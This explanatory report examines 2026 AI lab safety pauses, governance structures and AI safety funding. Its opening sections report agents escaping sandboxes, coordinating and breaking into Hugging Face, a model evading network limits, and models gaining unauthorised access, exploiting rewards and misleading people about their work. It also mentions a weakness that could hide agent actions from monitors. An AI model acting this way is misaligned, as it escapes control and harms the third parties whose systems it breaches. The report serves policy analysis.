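Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an independent testing organisation, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test scored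 them.

On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra, its next flagship model, might also have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Meeting its own standards now meant stopping work that its competitors could carry on with. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company said it had:

- stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume;
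- paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release;
- held back its largest planned training run of this kind.

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had also shifted resources towards safety. The company restarted the largest training run on 28 August, and GPT-6 Astra went on sale in early September.

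OpenAI wrote that the new security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" but didn't give a figure for either. It did estimate one expense that, unlike a pause, will continue. Automated monitors now watch its more advanced models whenever they use tools in training or testing, which adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used by the monitored work. The monitors alert staff, who are expected to stop the activity if they can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes.

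Despite the August repairs, a research model used a configuration error on 20 September to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. This pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences, and the agents found ways to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

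The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that on 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, disclosed several further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

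### Anthropic's reassigned engineers and paused tests

Anthropic made its largest visible shift of staff towards safety before any of its own incidents became public, and its policy did not require this. In early April 2026 its security team decided that Anthropic's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos, its newest model, was capable enough to attract well-resourced thieves, and the company's staff were using far more autonomous agents than before. Fixing this took people away from building new products, because they were the ones best able to help.

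Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some researchers moved from model training to the same work, and product teams stopped building most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) covered the reassignment alongside the summer's incidents, so the reassignment can look like a response to them.

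That spring Anthropic also froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models, for about a month. It had been creating environments faster than it could check them, much as the theory of racing would predict, and some rewarded models for cheating. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments then in use.

An Anthropic experiment shows why the checks matter. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had judged exploitable, then tested it in simulations. The model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The models Anthropic sells didn't behave this badly in the same cybersecurity simulations.

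On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests in an outside company's misconfigured environment. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own testing. Anthropic then paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its internal tests, and stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. By 31 August the tests and most of the training had resumed.

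Anthropic told Axios that the training pauses gave it time to add real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes. It also admitted in *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. The training pauses are better evidence of restraint than the halt to cybersecurity tests, which paused safety work and so probably cost little in sales.

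### The GPT-6.1 Astra release that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. It expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI shelved the model, giving up a product that developers were waiting for, and confirmed the decision the day before its annual developer conference.

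OpenAI had designed the model to keep going when it met an obstacle, which made it attractive but was also partly responsible for the fault. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says the model tried to use a tool or service without proper permission. The model was also more likely than earlier ones to mislead people about what it had done. The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws as FTC opens probe* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on reporting its work.

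This is weaker evidence of sacrifice than it looks. A business that lets an agent into its accounts wants it to respect permissions and report honestly, so paying customers would have noticed these faults. OpenAI could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra, and it may train later models from the same base, so the work wasn't wasted.

### What the pauses cost, and whether rivals slowed

Neither company has said how much revenue it lost. A rough calculation suggests that the direct cost to Anthropic was small. Its computing for training, research and internal use cost at least $228 million a week in the first half of 2026. If a tenth of that had stood idle for three weeks, Anthropic would have wasted about $68 million. If the 150 engineers each cost $500,000 a year and spent three months away from their products, that adds about $19 million. The total is about 1 percent of its computing bill for half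 a year. The idle share and the salaries are guesses, but the cost would still be small unless they were far too low.

The real figure may be even lower. Anthropic was short of computing power for its customers, so at least some idle chips could have earned money. Leaving features unbuilt probably cost the company more than the engineers' salaries, but nobody outside it can estimate how much.

In theory, losing time hurts a developer more than losing money. In Gan's model, a racing lab would accept a month's delay only if it cut the danger by at least 8.3 percent. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about 25 days in all, but some research continued, so they probably delayed its next model by less than that. By pausing to repair its defences after a break-in, OpenAI was also partly protecting itself. Another break-in could have brought lawsuits and lost customers, and the US Federal Trade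 Commission was already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies.

There is little evidence that any developer slowed down because a rival had. Anthropic paused training in the same summer as OpenAI, but mainly because of its own models' behaviour. OpenAI's disclosure did prompt Anthropic to look for similar incidents. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on LessWrong, describes Anthropic's pause as smaller than OpenAI's.

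Developers kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause, according to Reuters, and 9to5Google reported that Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Developers finish training a model well before they release it, so these launches don't show what was happening inside the companies that month. But OpenAI announced its first, two-week pause on 18 August, after it had ended, and Anthropic disclosed its own only at the end of August, so a rival that wanted to match either pause would have learned of it too late.

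Karnofsky had predicted in February that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. The pauses don't clearly refute his prediction, because they lasted only weeks and came after the companies' own models had broken into other people's systems.

### Who inside the company can say no

The people who decided on these pauses worked for the companies that paid for them. OpenAI and Anthropic also have legal structures meant to protect such decisions from investors.

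Both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Both are registered in Delaware, where the law lets directors put safety ahead of profit but does little to make them do so. Courts defer to any informed and disinterested decision that a sensible person could approve. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so victims of a cyberattack have no claim under these rules.

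#### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of the directors and, over time, a majority of the board. Their appointments include the technology executives Jay Kreps in 2024 and Reed Hastings in 2025. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

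The Trust has less say over individual models. Under version 3.0 of the scaling policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether safety measures are adequate. A risk report needs approval from both the board and the Trust only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models being dangerous too. This check is useful because competition makes that argument the most tempting one. In April 2026 the Trust also gained the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic had to consult the Trust on the new policy, but the Trust could not veto it and is not publicly known to have stopped a release.

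#### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. After a restructuring in October 2025, that nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. The Foundation's safety committee can order OpenAI to halt a release. On questions of safety, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns. The attorneys general of Delaware and California secured commitments like these before allowing the restructuring, which gives someone outside the company a way to enforce them.

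On paper, these powers are stronger than the Trust's. But the Foundation held about 26 percent of the business after the restructuring, so a higher share price also gives it more money for grants. Most of its directors also sit on the company's board. The committee can stop a release, but an OpenAI manager gave the public explanation for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

In the best-known use of the nonprofit's power, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days, with most of the board replaced. The dispute wasn't clearly about safety, but it showed that employees and investors who can take the business elsewhere can force a board with full legal control to back down.

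#### What a stock-market listing would change

Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026, and OpenAI has also been preparing to sell shares. Public companies have daily share prices and report results every quarter, so investors would see the cost of delaying a model long before they saw any benefit. Public shareholders may also value Anthropic's Trust less than the founders do, and might change it if they had enough votes.

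But listing also forces disclosure, as the computing costs and the training delay in Anthropic's prospectus show. It would also make the public purpose easier to enforce. Shareholders in a private company need 2 percent of the shares between them to sue over it, which would be $20 billion worth at a company valued at $1 trillion, while $2 million worth is enough in a listed company. The same shareholders could also complain that directors had neglected profits, and some probably would. Safety promises made to investors carry legal risk if they prove false, so lawyers may push companies to make vaguer ones.

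### The argument that restraint must be joint

In its August post, Anthropic distinguished between two kinds of pacing. Inside a company, pacing means choosing safety over speed when the two conflict. Across the industry, it means rules that stop companies from undercutting each other on safety, which Anthropic thinks governments must help set. Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" as soon as possible. Legality matters because competitors who privately agree to slow down could be breaking competition law. Some of Anthropic's leaders and many of its employees had recently signed an open letter asking for more coordination.

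Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026: placing independent evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and then cooperating between countries. The first step slows a company down least. Anthropic committed to it without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

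Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied a few days later that the industry didn't need a joint slowdown. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. OpenAI and Anthropic also held things back that summer without an agreement, which supports him up to a point. But those delays were short, and the companies mostly used them to fix problems that their own models had exposed. They are little evidence of whether one company would accept a year's delay while its rivals kept going.

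Anthropic's policy describes this as a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from holding back together. Karnofsky, who is also at Anthropic, disagrees. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, so the situation isn't a prisoner's dilemma. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, this is the case in which racing is the only stable outcome. If he is right, public promises and open letters won't be enough to slow those companies down, and only a law could.

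Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic believes only strong regulation can solve the problem, it should be campaigning harder for it. The gap between Anthropic's argument and its efforts also makes the argument easy to use as an excuse, because a company can always point to a rival that hasn't stopped.

A joint slowdown could also protect the companies that are already ahead. If every developer halved its rate of progress, a follower would need twice as long to catch up, and the leader could keep selling the best model in the meantime. Anthropic's policy includes a note that rules should spare smaller developers unnecessary paperwork, which would lower their cost of complying but wouldn't help them catch up any sooner. If the danger is real, this advantage for the leaders doesn't justify rejecting joint restraint, but it is a reason to distrust a version they design.

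Companies could make safety commitments that don't depend on their rivals. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic set a minimum level of staff or investment for the goals in its safety roadmap. Anthropic revised its scaling policy four times between April and July 2026, but its list of changes includes no such minimum.

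## Grants from foundations and governments

Foundations, wealthy individuals and governments fund nonprofit laboratories and universities to do much of the safety work that AI developers have little reason to pay for. These funders don't sell the results, so they have to judge which work is worth funding without customer demand to guide them.

### Coefficient Giving, where staff choose

Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. According to Manifund, 43 of the 119 people who work on Coefficient Giving's grants are on AI teams. They find most projects through their own research instead of waiting for applications.

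At Coefficient Giving, one staff member, the primary investigator, looks into a project and makes the case for it. A typical grant then needs active approval from only one other person, according to Coefficient's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Coefficient recently took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, is setting up to bring top mathematicians into AI safety.

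Coefficient's staff have also urged existing grantees to plan for bigger computing budgets and higher salaries, and they help start organisations they think should exist. In 2026 Coefficient approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

Coefficient runs some open calls. One, for work on AI governance, typically offered $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, according to *Request for Proposals*. Project Tailwind, which Coefficient launched in September 2026, invites founders to propose new safety organisations and can provide from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

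This arrangement is quick and can support very large projects, but it gives a few people a great deal of influence. In the recruitment post *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a member of Coefficient's staff estimated that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Recruiters have a reason to make a job sound important, but the estimate fits Coefficient's plan to commit over $1 billion to AI in 2026, which is about $23 million for each of those 43 people.

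Funders' beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive affect which research gets done. Coefficient's head of AI and biosecurity grants expects it sooner than before, and one of its teams works only on what to do if it arrives within a few years. A researcher with a 15-year programme may find it harder to get funding there. Coefficient thinks most of its work is worth doing even if AI develops slowly, and its other teams hedge across different timelines. It also says it turns down many good proposals to concentrate on its most important priorities.

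### The Survival and Flourishing Fund, where evaluators take turns

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, pays for most of the grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises. The fund does not have permanent staff choose projects. For each round it recruits a new group of evaluators, called Recommenders, and combines their preferences with software. It calls this the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) described how it works, and the main steps are still the same:

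1. Each evaluator enters a marginal value function for each applicant, which gives the value of one more dollar to that applicant after it has received a certain amount.
2. An algorithm gives out money on behalf of each evaluator in turn. On each turn the money goes where that evaluator thinks the next dollar would do most good.
3. The evaluators discuss the results, using votes to choose which applicants to talk about. They revise their functions and the software recalculates the grants. This continues until the last meeting.
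4. The funder enters similar functions for the evaluators themselves, which set how much money to give out on each one's advice.
5. The funder makes final adjustments to the grants.

Suppose three evaluators have $200,000 each and take turns giving out $100,000 at a time. One of them loves lab A, which the other two consider worthless. All three like lab B and think slightly less of lab C. The scores below are the value each evaluator places on each $100,000 a lab receives, up to the amount the lab can use.

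| Lab | First evaluator's score | Score from each of the others | Most it can use | Grant when evaluators take turns | Grant if the scores were averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| B | 5 | 5 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| C | 4 | 4 | $300,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |

The first evaluator gives both turns to lab A. The others fill up lab B, and the last turn goes to lab C. If the fund averaged the scores, lab A would score 3 and get nothing.

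The fund deliberately uses a process that, it says, generally favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everybody mildly supports. That suits a young field in which nobody knows which ideas will work, although it also lets through projects that most evaluators would reject. In 2025 the fund recommended $667,000 for a company called Ovelle Bio, and two evaluators publicly disowned the grant.

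The Survival and Flourishing Fund has since added a counterweight, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated evaluator whose preferences are the average of all the other evaluators' (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). Two grants from that round show its effect. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, was due to get $1,607,000. All but $46,000 of that came from the three evaluators of the "Freedom Track", a group recruited to look for projects that prevent concentrations of power, and none came from the simulated evaluator. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, was due to get $919,000, including $676,000 from the simulated evaluator.

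Applicants can also ask for a matching pledge, which the funder pays only if other donors contribute. The software scores such applications more highly because they bring in outside money. Matching pledges made up $9.7 million of the $34.3 million recommended in 2025.

#### How much control the funder keeps

The S-Process spreads the search for projects across several evaluators, but the funder still decides whose judgement to trust. In 2025 the fund expected the Freedom Track's three evaluators to direct between $2 million and $4 million, but they directed $14 million, almost as much as the six evaluators on the main track. In 2026 the Freedom Track's total was $31.2 million, more than twice the main track's, according to Manifund. An applicant's chances may therefore depend as much on which evaluators favour it as on how many do.

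Tallinn also publishes his priorities, which include liability laws, speed limits and off-switches for AI. Manifund's list of them adds constructive work such as safety specifications. Someone who believes AI needs no new restrictions can still apply, but would probably send a different proposal to another donor.

### Small grants and how long people wait

BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, gives small grants quickly. A student who needs $3,000 for computing time can't wait half a year, and the request is too small to justify a week's investigation by a large foundation. By 1 November 2026, BlueDot had made 1,181 "Rapid Grants" averaging about $3,000, based on an application that takes about 15 minutes. It had also made 95 grants averaging about $59,000 to people changing careers.

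The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a quick route to funding called Speculation Grants. About 40 trusted people, each with a budget of $400,000 to $500,000, can approve requests themselves. Only applicants who receive one of these grants are guaranteed a place in the fund's main round.

| Route | Usual size | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grant | Up to $20,000 | 5 days on average |
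| BlueDot Career Transition Grant | Up to $200,000 | 12 days on average |
| Transformative AI Fund | $10,000 to $150,000 | 6 to 8 weeks, currently longer |
| Coefficient's open calls for training and events | Varies | Within 3 months |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, main round | About $550,000 on average in 2026 | About 5 months |

Small funds can close quickly. The Long-Term Future Fund gave out $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024, mostly in grants of $10,000 to $150,000. It gave only $1.2 million in 2025 and closed in August 2026. Its managers partly blamed friction within its parent organisation over grants to individuals, companies and work close to policy. The Transformative AI Fund replaced it, starting with about $0.9 million from the old fund.

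Small funders also reject most applicants. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* programme received 581 applications in 2026 and funded 33 of them, with an average grant of about $30,000.

### How much the largest funders give

Manifund's totals for AI safety funders combine what donors have given, what they have promised and what they hope to give. The table below separates these. The figures for Coefficient and for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round come from their own announcements, and most of the others come from Manifund, which relies partly on estimates.

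| Funder | 2025 | 2026, on record by 1 November | 2026, planned or estimated | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | $287 million in its database, plus at least $240 million announced | Over $1 billion | AI safety, security and training; the database figure includes some other risks |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million | No figure | $200 million, from a page since removed | AI safety grants it recommends to other donors |
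| Macroscopic | About $30 million | No figure | Up to $100 million | AI, animal welfare, and reason and democracy |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | Over $60 million "mobilized" | About $100 million | AI safety in Asia and Europe |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34 million | $63 million | $6–12 million more in themed rounds | Mostly AI; the themed rounds cover climate, animals and human enhancement |
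| Lightcone Commons | Not yet running | No results published | About $45 million | Mostly AI safety |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $2.8 million through Manifund alone | $25–40 million | AI safety projects that need money quickly |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | No total | About $20 million | Academic research |

These add up to about $500 million for 2025, with 70 percent from Coefficient. The plans for 2026 add up to about $1.55 billion.

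#### Three figures for one foundation

Manifund puts Coefficient's AI safety funding for 2025 at $409 million, while Coefficient itself puts it at $351 million. Manifund added together two of Coefficient's public grant lists, $324 million for AI and $85 million for global catastrophic risks more generally. The second list may include grants unrelated to AI. Coefficient's own figure covers technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people).

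Sources also disagree about what the 2026 figure covers. Manifund describes Coefficient's $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks in general. But in September 2026, Coefficient Giving reported "over $1 billion" for its AI work alone and counted biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million so far that year. The foundation's own description is more reliable.

Coefficient appears to count all of a three-year grant in the year it promises the money, so a billion dollars in commitments would not all pay for research in 2026. If the grants last two and a half years on average, the billion will pay for about $400 million of work a year. That would still be a large increase, but much smaller than if the full amount were spent in one year.

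#### Money that appears twice

The table leaves out BlueDot and Manifund to avoid counting some money twice. In 2025 Coefficient gave BlueDot a three-year grant of $25.6 million, and BlueDot passes some of that on as small grants. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants on Manifund's platform, so its donors also show up there. Some overlap probably remains, since Longview advises donors whose grants could appear in another row.

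The table also leaves out the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is mostly shares in OpenAI.

Different funds sometimes share donors. Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $63 million in 2026, and Tallinn supplied the rest. Both men also back Lightcone Commons, a new fund that uses a method like the S-Process. If the plans for 2026 hold, Moskovitz and Tuna will supply roughly two-thirds of the total.

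### Two laboratories that live on grants

#### FAR.AI

FAR.AI raised more than $30 million in commitments during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). It planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, start a governance team and train at least 20 fellows a year. It thanked five main supporters in the announcement: Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund.

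FAR.AI described this as diversified funding that would help it stay independent and survive changes in what donors want. It didn't say how much each supporter gave. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, which copies Coefficient's grant records, lists a $28,675,000 grant from Coefficient to FAR.AI over three years from September 2025. If that is right, Coefficient probably provided around nine-tenths of the total.

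The Survival and Flourishing Fund's part was $919,000. It had paid up to $200,000 of that in advance as a Speculation Grant, and the other $719,000 was a matching pledge that depended on FAR.AI finding other donors.

FAR.AI has five supporters but depends almost entirely on one, Coefficient. Losing any of the others would be a setback, but FAR.AI would probably have to close most of its new programmes if it lost Coefficient. The grant does run for three years, at about $9.6 million a year, so FAR.AI can hire researchers without warning them that their jobs might end within a year.

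#### Redwood Research

Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory known for work on controlling AI systems that might be working against their developers, is growing much faster. Its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

Reports of Redwood's funding differ. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (The Next Web, 4 September), put its grant at $36 million. A few days later, Coefficient announced more than $70 million over the next two years. The simplest explanation is that $36 million is one year's funding, since two years at that rate would come to $72 million. Neither source states this, and the $36 million could also be an earlier grant that the new one replaced or added to. Either way, Coefficient's commitment averages more than $35 million a year.

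Redwood doesn't appear in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list of grants. That may be because it didn't apply, but other donors also have a reason to avoid funding groups that Coefficient already supports. Suppose Redwood needs $35 million and Coefficient is willing to pay all of it. If Tallinn gives Redwood $2 million, Coefficient can give $2 million less, and Redwood has the same budget. Tallinn would do more good by supporting a group that Coefficient won't fund.

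One of the fund's 2026 evaluators makes this point in *SFF is very suboptimal*, adding that Good Ventures is often happy for more flexible donors not to fund its grantees. As a result, donors who are each trying to use their money well leave a laboratory with a single funder. A laboratory that wants several funders for the sake of its independence may have to persuade some of them to spend their money less efficiently.

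### What happens when a donor disappears

The FTX Future Fund shows how quickly a large funder can fail. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched it in February 2022, planning to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly up to $1 billion. It supported work on AI safety, pandemics and other long-term problems, and had committed about $130 million by mid-2022.

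In November customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, which couldn't pay them. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, a day before the exchange filed for bankruptcy. They warned that the fund probably couldn't honour many of its commitments. Some people had already left jobs or hired staff because they expected grants that they never received.

Groups that had already received FTX grants also risked having to return them, because FTX had used customers' deposits and US bankruptcy law allows administrators to recover some payments made before a collapse. The Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit, said it would return its $1.25 million grant. The field's other large donor, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient), invited applications from people who had lost funding, so the recovery depended on it.

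Coefficient's money is much less likely to disappear this way, since Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook and he has been giving it away for over a decade. But more of the field now depends on him. A fall in his wealth, a change of mind or a falling-out with a grantee could each do damage, and no other foundation in the table gives enough to replace Coefficient. Multi-year grants reduce this risk only if the donor pays early, because FTX's unpaid promises turned out to be worthless.

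New donors would reduce the risk, but many of the largest potential donors own shares in AI companies, so their giving would rise and fall with those companies' valuations.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round

A donor can also cause problems for grantees by deciding slowly, even if it has enough money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund closed applications for its 2026 main round on 22 April and announced the results on 30 September. One of the complaints in *SFF is very suboptimal* is that the process is slow. Five months is a long wait for a project that can't start until it has secured a year's funding.

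The evaluator who wrote the post had been told to expect 30 hours of work and spent much longer. There were about 200 applications, up from 120 the year before, and the evaluator thinks they read none in full because the applications were so long. Evaluators often relied on AI-written summaries, and the software sometimes lost their notes. Some also seemed not to understand the functions they were entering. One entered functions in which no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and changed some of them after the post's writer objected. A commenter who thought they might be the person who entered those functions said the limit made more sense in context, but agreed with the rest of the post.

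A reply from the fund's side corrected several of these claims. Evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 applications. The edit log showed that four notes had reverted or lost text, and the team could restore them. Speculators had also approved more than $8 million in April and May, so some groups had not waited. The critic still thought the fund did more good than harm and probably achieved over half of what a better system could with the same budget.

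#### Grants that evaluators recommended and didn't happen

Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant process, takes responsibility for the effects of the grants it handles and can refuse to handle a grant. In 2026 it asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. Evaluators were wrongly told in early messages that this panel could approve or veto grants. The fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) attributes the error to internal confusion, for which SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility.

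Four of the nine organisations agreed to be named, including FAR.AI, which had received a recommendation from the fund the year before. In a small field, the people who understand a proposal best are often its competitors. SFC limits this conflict of interest by treating their opinions as advice, but it also keeps each organisation's opinion secret from the evaluators, so nobody outside SFC and the funders can check for bias.

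Ashkie wrote that the process had delayed decisions, angered some evaluators and left some recommended applications without funding. SFC says it doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to support work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. Those are reasonable concerns for a donor, but a campaign group may find it hard to know in advance which of its posters SFC would object to. SFC also expects to refuse more AI-related grants if the field becomes more chaotic.

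On 3 October, three days after the announcement, the fund withdrew its recommended grant to an independent researcher because of public statements it called objectionable and contrary to its values. The researcher kept an earlier Speculation Grant. The round's total fell from $64.6 million to $63.1 million between the announcement and mid-October.

The total was still more than twice the fund's estimate of $14 million to $28 million. The 2025 round had also exceeded its estimate of $10 million to $20 million, and the 2024 round paid out $19.9 million against an estimate of $5 million to $15 million, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. Groups can't use the extra money to hire people until it arrives.

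### Public money

#### Britain

The British government set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, originally as a task force with £100 million. By 2025 it had a budget of about £66 million a year (roughly $83 million), more than any foundation in the table gave that year except Coefficient. AISI spends much of its budget on its own staff, who test models and study how to make them safer.

Its grant programme, the Alignment Project, is smaller. OpenAI added $7.5 million in February 2026, bringing the total to more than £27 million ($34 million), Business Today reported. Projects usually get between £50,000 and £1 million, and some also get computing power and expert advice. They cover subjects that safety laboratories often neglect, such as economics, cryptography and game theory.

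The Alignment Project is only partly publicly funded. OpenAI provides about 22 percent of the money. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund have also contributed, but most of them haven't said how much. OpenAI says its money doesn't influence which projects AISI selects. That is easier to believe because a government institute runs the competition rather than a company, but researchers may still hesitate to criticise a sponsor they hope will contribute again.

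The whole pool is about as large as one year of Coefficient's support for Redwood.

Britain also has a more speculative programme, Safeguarded AI, for which its Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million. The programme aims to produce mathematical guarantees about how an AI system will behave. A company selling chatbots has little reason to fund research that may take many years and may not work.

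#### The United States, the European Union and Canada

AI Forge is a joint programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the US National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic science. They run it with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It supports university-led research on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance (evidence that a system will behave as intended). Each award in its second cycle is worth about $1.5 million over one year, and only US universities can apply.

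A doctoral student takes about five years to finish, so a professor who wins a one-year award still has to find money for the rest of the student's degree. Coefficient's three-year grant to FAR.AI is more useful for building a team.

The European Union has paid for safety work mainly through its AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI law. In 2025 the office offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help in assessing risks from the most capable models. In 2024 Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for its own safety institute. Each of these sums is small compared with the foundations' budgets. National research councils also pay for computer science that may turn out to help with safety, but nobody counts it as safety funding.

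#### What governments fund that donors don't

Governments pay for permanent teams that can test a model before its release. AISI found one of the summer's incidents involving Claude during its own tests. A nonprofit can run such tests, but only if the developer gives it access. A government can also give its testers classified information about weapons and cyberattacks. That information is hard to replace when testers are judging whether a chatbot's instructions for a pathogen would work.

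Governments also fund university researchers who have never heard of Coefficient or the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and they can keep doing so for decades if parliaments approve the money. Their grants come with restrictions, such as AI Forge's limit to American universities.

Private donors can fund work that a government would find awkward to support, such as campaigns against its own policy. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.6 million for the AI Policy Institute, which polls the public and argues for regulation, and $516,000 for Encode, an advocacy group founded by students.

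Governments have their own priorities, and elections can change them. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to emphasise crime and national security. A few months later the Trump administration dropped the word "safety" from the name of the American institute, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

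## Safety funding that comes from AI companies and their shareholders

Many of the people who could pay for AI safety work over the next few years own shares in AI companies. When customers and investors make such a company more valuable, its founders, staff and early backers get rich, and some of them promise part of that wealth to safety work. Suppose an engineer promises shares worth $5 million to a charity when her employer is worth $1 trillion. The charity gets $7.5 million if the company's value rises to $1.5 trillion, but only $1 million if it falls to $200 billion.

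Some existing safety funders have invested in Anthropic. According to the company's announcement at the time, Jaan Tallinn led its first funding round in 2021, and the other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. The Center has since become Macroscopic, one of the larger funders of safety work. These investors may have sold or given away their shares since then.

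### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation holds the largest pool of AI wealth set aside for charity. Its 26 percent stake in the business was worth about $130 billion when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation also holds a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. At the end of 2025, its shares were worth about $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

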